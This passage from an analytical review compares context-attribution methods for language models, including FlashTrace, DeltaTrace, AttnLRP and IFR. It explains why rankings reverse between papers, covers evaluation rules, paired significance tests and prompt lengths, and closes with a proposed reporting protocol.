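| Perturbation | 6.0 | 26.7 | 32.9 | 35.4 |
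| REAGENT | 4.5 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 35.4 |
| CLP | 13.0 | 29.1 | 33.5 | 64.6 |
| IFR | 13.6 | 81.2 | 26.8 | 85.4 |
| AttnLRP | 21.2 | 83.4 | 18.9 | 87.5 |
| FlashTrace | 69.8 | 72.4 | 38.4 | 75.0 |
| DeltaTrace | not tested | 93.8 | not tested | 85.4 |

On variable tracking, FlashTrace leads AttnLRP by 49 points in one paper and trails it by 11 in the other. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP has the lowest score in Pan and colleagues' paper and the highest in *DeltaTrace*. Someone choosing a method for multi-hop questions would rule out AttnLRP after reading only Pan and colleagues, but might start with it after reading only *DeltaTrace*.

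The two papers follow different rules:

| | Pan and colleagues, both tasks | *DeltaTrace*, variable tracking | *DeltaTrace*, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens ranked | the whole user prompt | the passage body | the passage body |
| Target span | everything after the reasoning | the answer | the full response |
| Budget | 10% | 10% here, up to 30% for longer chains | 30% |
| Unit selected | token | token | whole sentence |
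| Gold evidence | assignments in the chain, or gold paragraphs | assignments in the chain | marked sentences |
| Score per example | share of gold tokens found | share of gold tokens found | 1 if every fact is found, otherwise 0 |
| Recursive passes in FlashTrace | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Negative scores | not stated | set to zero | set to zero |

### What could explain the reversal

Both papers use the same budget, unit, gold evidence and scoring formula on this variable-tracking task, so none of these can explain the reversal. The number of recursive passes can't explain it either, because AttnLRP has no such setting and its score rose by 62 points, while FlashTrace's rose by less than 3.

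The needle tasks show roughly what the extra passes do, because *DeltaTrace* kept the original tokens and budget there, and the other five methods' scores match those of Pan and colleagues to rounding. With three passes instead of one, FlashTrace's recovery fell on five of the six needle tasks, by 0.9 to 2.2 points, and rose by 0.2 points on the task with eight keys. These small changes reverse two close comparisons. On the task with two keys, FlashTrace scores 48.3% with one pass and 46.3% with three, while IFR scores 47.1%. With eight keys, FlashTrace trails AttnLRP by about 0.1 points with one pass and leads by about as much with three. *DeltaTrace* therefore compared its method with a slightly weaker version of FlashTrace on most needle tasks. Its method would still have led the one-pass version on all six, by at least 4.8 points.

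Three differences remain for variable tracking: the tokens ranked, the target span and the treatment of negative scores.

The choice of which tokens to rank could by itself explain the difference between AttnLRP's scores of 21.2% and 83.4%. Suppose a 1,024-token prompt has 300 tokens outside the passage body and 36 in the target chain. The lower score would then mean that about 8 chain tokens are among the top 102 in the whole prompt, and the higher score that about 30 are among the top 72 in the body. A single ordering can produce both scores if question and instruction tokens take about 80 of the top 102 places. FlashTrace's score would barely change if most of its highest-ranked tokens were already in the body.

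The target span may matter too. For the baselines, Pan and colleagues average over the final text, which gives any connecting words as much weight as the variable names. If *DeltaTrace* explained only the names, its attributions would contain less noise from those words. Negative scores are a less likely cause, because AttnLRP can produce them but IFR can't, and IFR's recovery rose even more, from 13.6% to 81.2%.

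An evaluator could separate the effects of token choice and target by scoring each method four times, once for each combination. Only a change of target requires new attributions, because stored scores can be reused when the tokens change. This comparison should be easy to run with FlashTrace, since its code page lists the target span and the number of passes as user settings, and the program returns separate scores for each pass.

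The published numbers don't allow the same separation for HotpotQA, because every rule in the table changed. Even the best possible scores differ. If the gold paragraphs take up 200 of the 1,024 tokens, no method can recover more than about 51% of them with a 10% budget, so FlashTrace's 38.4% is three quarters of the maximum. In *DeltaTrace*'s version, a method can score 100% whenever the marked sentences fit within 30% of the passage tokens.

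*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics of attribution, proposes a check before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Confirm that both explain the same output quantity and score the same units.
2. Compare how each represents missing input, including the placeholder or reference text.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
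4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of this.

The same check works when two papers disagree about a method. The HotpotQA comparison fails at the first step, and the variable-tracking comparison may fail there too, depending on what *DeltaTrace* counts as the answer.

### Recovery and deletion scores that disagree

The choice of score can also change the ranking of methods within a single paper. The next table shows *DeltaTrace*'s results on needle tasks that ask for several keys. Recovery is in percent, and a lower RISE is better.

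| Task | FlashTrace: recovery | FlashTrace: RISE | IFR: recovery | IFR: RISE | DeltaTrace: recovery | DeltaTrace: RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 46.3 | 0.068 | 47.1 | 0.075 | 67.2 | 0.072 |
| 4 keys | 39.6 | 0.113 | 32.8 | 0.115 | 47.2 | 0.145 |
| 8 keys | 7.7 | 0.352 | 1.2 | 0.371 | 13.6 | 0.429 |

DeltaTrace has the highest recovery in every row, and FlashTrace has the lowest RISE. With eight keys, DeltaTrace recovers eleven times as much of the gold evidence as IFR, which recovers almost none, but IFR has the better RISE.

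Question tokens might explain both this and the low recovery with eight keys. When a method gives a high rank to a key's name in the question, that lowers its recovery, but deleting the name may well make the response less likely, which improves RISE. Both results would then be accurate. An evaluator could test this by leaving the question out of both the ranking and the deletion.

Another flaw in the comparison is that *DeltaTrace* tested two versions of FlashTrace, using three recursive passes for recovery and one for RISE. For its own method, it ranked tokens by positive scores for recovery and by signed scores for RISE. No published table gives both recovery and RISE for the same three-pass FlashTrace ranking.

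Recovery and the deletion test seem to conflict even more clearly on variable tracking. Averaged over the four tasks, AttnLRP recovers 79.0% of the evidence and IFR 79.4%, but AttnLRP's RISE is worse on every task, at roughly two to three times IFR's. The high recovery and the poor RISE may come from different rankings, because AttnLRP's RISE scores match those of Pan and colleagues, in whose results it recovered only about 20% of the evidence. Some conflict remains, since on the task with three chains Pan and colleagues found that IFR recovered less of the evidence than AttnLRP (13.6% against 21.2%) but had half the RISE.

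*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports that two deletion-based scores disagree on HotpotQA. One is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the top-ranked piece of text, and the other is the ablation correlation. Higher values are better for both.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: fall | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Qwen3 8B: fall | Qwen3 8B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
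| ContextCite | 41.7 | 0.87 | 45.2 | 0.87 |
| AttriBoT | 23.3 | 0.76 | 92.2 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM | 22.3 | 0.71 | 88.7 | 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.9 | 0.12 | 3.5 | 0.12 |

By the first score, ContextCite is best on Llama, scoring nearly twice as high as AttriBoT. On Qwen, AttriBoT scores about twice as high as ContextCite and narrowly beats TracLLM. By the correlation, ContextCite is best on both models. The researchers note that AttriBoT computes its scores in nearly the same way, by removing one piece of text, while the correlation is close to what ContextCite is fitted to predict. TokenShapley comes last on every score.

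They also propose a measure based on correct answers instead of probabilities. Let *A* be the model's accuracy under each condition, and let the explanation select its top *k* pieces of text. Then

> utility = (*A*_top only − *A*_no text) / (*A*_full − *A*_no text)
>
> removal impact = (*A*_full − *A*_without top) / (*A*_full − *A*_no text)

The overall score is the square root of the product of utility and removal impact, so a method needs to do well on both. The researchers calculated it on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six pieces of text. With Qwen3 32B and *k* = 3, TracLLM had a utility of 1.00 and a removal impact of 0.44. Its three pieces were enough to restore all of the accuracy that the full text adds, but taking them out removed less than half of that gain, so the other three pieces must have contained much of the same information. TracLLM had the highest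 overall score in seven of nine combinations of model and *k*, although it didn't lead on either score for HotpotQA. The two comparisons use different questions as well as different measures, so the measure alone may not explain the change in ranking.

Researchers who rank parts of the model instead of parts of the prompt run into the same problem. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the 50 attention heads that matter most for retrieval. It disables each set of heads in six models and measures the loss of accuracy on MuSiQue and on BABILong, another long-context benchmark. The paper's own method caused the largest loss in six of the twelve pairings of model and benchmark. On MuSiQue, an older method based on attention weights caused a larger loss for both Gemma-3 models and for OLMo-3.1-32B. Disabling 50 random heads changed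 accuracy by at most 0.05 in eleven of the twelve pairings, so the losses don't come from disabling just any 50 heads.

### One question out of 48

The released HotpotQA set has 48 examples. Pan and colleagues mention 66 in their appendix, but their RISE scores match those that *DeltaTrace* reports for 48, so both papers probably used the smaller set. On this set, AttnLRP scores 87.5% and DeltaTrace 85.4%, a difference of one example.

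DeltaTrace leads FlashTrace by five questions, 41 to 36. The Wilson interval, a common formula for the 95% interval of a percentage, is about 73% to 93% for DeltaTrace and 61% to 85% for FlashTrace. The intervals overlap widely, but that doesn't settle whether one method is better, because both methods explained the same responses. Some questions are easy or hard for every method. The intervals include this variation as uncertainty about each score, but it largely cancels out when the evaluator compares the methods question by question.

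Only the questions on which the methods differ can show which method is better, and the published totals don't include the number of these questions. The table shows the two extreme possibilities for that number.

| | Both succeed | Only DeltaTrace | Only FlashTrace | Neither | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least disagreement | 36 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Most disagreement | 29 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0.36 |

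The last column is from a sign test. If the methods were equally good, each question on which they differ would be equally likely to favor either one. With five such questions, the probability that all of them favor the same method is 2/32, or about 0.06. So even in the case most favorable to DeltaTrace, the difference isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, an evaluator would need roughly 70 questions if the methods rarely disagree and 280 if they disagree as often as in the second row. HotpotQA's validation set is large enough for either, with more than 7,000 questions.

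*DeltaTrace* repeats the comparison on Qwen3.5-9B, where its own method finds every fact in 46 of the 48 examples and FlashTrace does so in 28. The sign test gives a probability below 0.001 however the successes overlap. This is strong evidence of a difference between the methods, unlike the totals for Qwen3-8B, which look similar in a table of percentages.

A small sample can also reverse a ranking. In *DeltaTrace*'s appendix, its method has a lower (better) RISE than FlashTrace, 0.057 to 0.069, on the eight development examples, which are the first eight of the needle task with two keys. On all 100 examples, FlashTrace is slightly ahead, 0.068 to 0.072. The 100 apparently include the eight development examples, which gives DeltaTrace's method a small advantage in the final average too.

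For scores like RISE that aren't simply right or wrong, the evaluator can calculate a paired interval by resampling. They draw as many questions as the set contains, at random with replacement, and average the difference between the two methods' scores on those questions. After repeating this several thousand times, they take the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Neither paper gives such intervals in its main comparisons, so it is hard to know whether a RISE of 0.0275 on HotpotQA is really better than one of 0.0331.

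Counting wins can overstate the evidence when the tests are related. DeltaTrace has the lowest RISE on 10 of 13 tasks, but ten of the 13 are variants produced by the same generator. Walker and Ewetz report that CAGE won all 40 of its faithfulness tests on MoreHopQA and a second dataset. Those tests combine five attribution methods, two datasets, two models and two metrics, and one of the metrics, MAS, includes the other, RISE, in its formula. The consistent results are encouraging, but they are much weaker evidence than 40 independent wins.

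### What the rankings were tested on

Every RULER result in Pan and colleagues' main table comes from prompts of 1,024 tokens, although their appendix describes lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and their text mentions performance "up to the maximum evaluated length". The original RULER evaluation tested models at 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Other researchers have tested attribution on longer prompts, mostly with models of similar size:

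| Study | Length of the text | Models explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, main RULER tests | 1,024 tokens | Qwen-3 8B |
| *DeltaTrace* | the same prompts | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | 512 to 2,048 tokens | Mamba |
| Zhang and colleagues, hidden password | 1,000 to 10,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B, a 14B Qwen model |
| Wang and colleagues, inserted answers | averages of 10,600 to 18,400 words | mainly Llama-3.1-8B |

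None of the studies in this table tested FlashTrace or DeltaTrace at 10,000 tokens or more. The nearest evidence is Pan and colleagues' extra run on HotpotQA. When the length increased from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, RISE improved from 0.036 to 0.025 for FlashTrace, from 0.059 to 0.040 for IFR and from 0.383 to 0.232 for AttnLRP. They take this as a sign that FlashTrace is reliable on long text. But the test deletes 5% of the prompt at each step, about 102 tokens at the shorter length and 205 at the longer one. If the extra length consists of distractors, the first step can remove twice as much of the evidence, so RISE should fall for any method that ranks the evidence near the top.

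A budget set as a percentage of the prompt can be too generous when the prompt is long. In a 128,000-token prompt, 10% is 12,800 tokens, so a method could get credit for recovering a 20-token needle even if it ranked hundreds of irrelevant sentences higher.

Pan and colleagues also kept only responses that Qwen-3 8B got right, and neither paper reports removing the gold evidence to see whether the model needed it. This matters little for random needle values, but it could matter a great deal for HotpotQA, because many answers in the audit by Tao and colleagues stayed correct after such removals.

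Testing on a second model helps confirm a ranking only if that model generated the responses being explained. In Pan and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, FlashTrace, IFR and AttnLRP finished in the same order as on Qwen, with average RISE scores on RULER of 0.171, 0.206 and 0.398. This is useful support, but it covers only three methods and has no breakdown by task. *DeltaTrace*'s test on a second model is harder to interpret. According to its specification, both models use the released stored responses, so Qwen3.5-9B was apparently scoring text that Qwen3-8B had written. If so, the results would describe how Qwen3.5-9B reads that text, and nobody checked whether it would have answered the questions correctly itself.

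What a model has memorized can also change how a method ranks the pieces of context, even when the prompt stays the same. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares each method's rankings before and after training models on half of the documents that supply the text for its cybersecurity questions. The agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most.

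Claims about speed also depend on the lengths tested. FlashTrace was more than 130 times as fast as IFR on a 5,000-token response to a 100-token input. On the 4,096-token HotpotQA prompts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR 12.7 and AttnLRP 2.6. For long documents with short answers, FlashTrace was therefore only about 1.4 times as fast as IFR, and it took more than three times as long as AttnLRP.

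### A reporting protocol

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items that any attribution study should report, including the exact output explained, the units scored, the reference input, the computing budget and the known failures of the method. For retrieval and multi-hop tasks, an evaluator can turn these into a procedure:

1. **Audit the items.** Run the removal audit, with its controls, on the model whose outputs the methods will explain. Report scores on all the items and on those where the model needed the evidence.
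2. **Fix the target span.** Choose the answer or the full response before running any method, and use the same tokens for every method and for the deletion test. *Tracing the Evidence*, for example, generates one response per question and keeps it fixed for all the methods it compares.
3. **Fix the tokens ranked.** For evidence recovery, leave out the question, the instructions and any solved example. Break ties at random, and treat negative scores the same way for every method.
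4. **Include simple baselines.** Score a random ranking and a string-matching one. It also helps to run each attribution method on a copy of the model with random weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts that one popular method for image classifiers, guided backpropagation, produced similar pictures whether or not the weights were random. If a method still finds the needle in a randomized model, it isn't detecting anything the model learned.
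5. **Give the ceiling.** Print the best possible score next to each result, since a recovery of 50% can be perfect or poor.
6. **Vary the budget and the mask.** Report recovery at several budgets, in tokens as well as percentages. Run the deletion test once with a placeholder and once with whole sentences removed. If a test keeps tokens in proportion to their scores, make every method keep the same amount on average, as Huang and Chan do.
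7. **Use both kinds of score on the same ranking.** Report evidence recovery and a test of the model's behavior. For multi-hop questions, add an insertion test, because deletion alone can miss a missing hop. If the scores disagree, publish both orders without averaging them.
8. **Report paired intervals.** Give the number of questions and the interval for the difference between methods. For right-or-wrong scores, also give the number of questions on which only one of the two succeeded. Keep the questions used for development out of the final average.
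9. **Repeat on a second model.** Let it write its own responses, and audit the items again.

Publishing every token's score for every example would let others change the budget, the eligible tokens or the treatment of ties without rerunning the model. They could then settle at least part of the dispute over AttnLRP on variable tracking within a few hours.

The procedure takes many model runs, and most of them can come from the random orders. Testing five methods on 300 two-hop questions, with 20 steps, two kinds of mask, and both deletion and insertion, takes 400 runs per question for the methods and six for the audit. Fifty random orders would add 4,000 runs per question, for a total of about 1.3 million. Because the random scores are averaged over 300 questions, five orders per question should be enough, which reduces the total to about 240,000 runs for each model, not counting the computation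 of the attributions.
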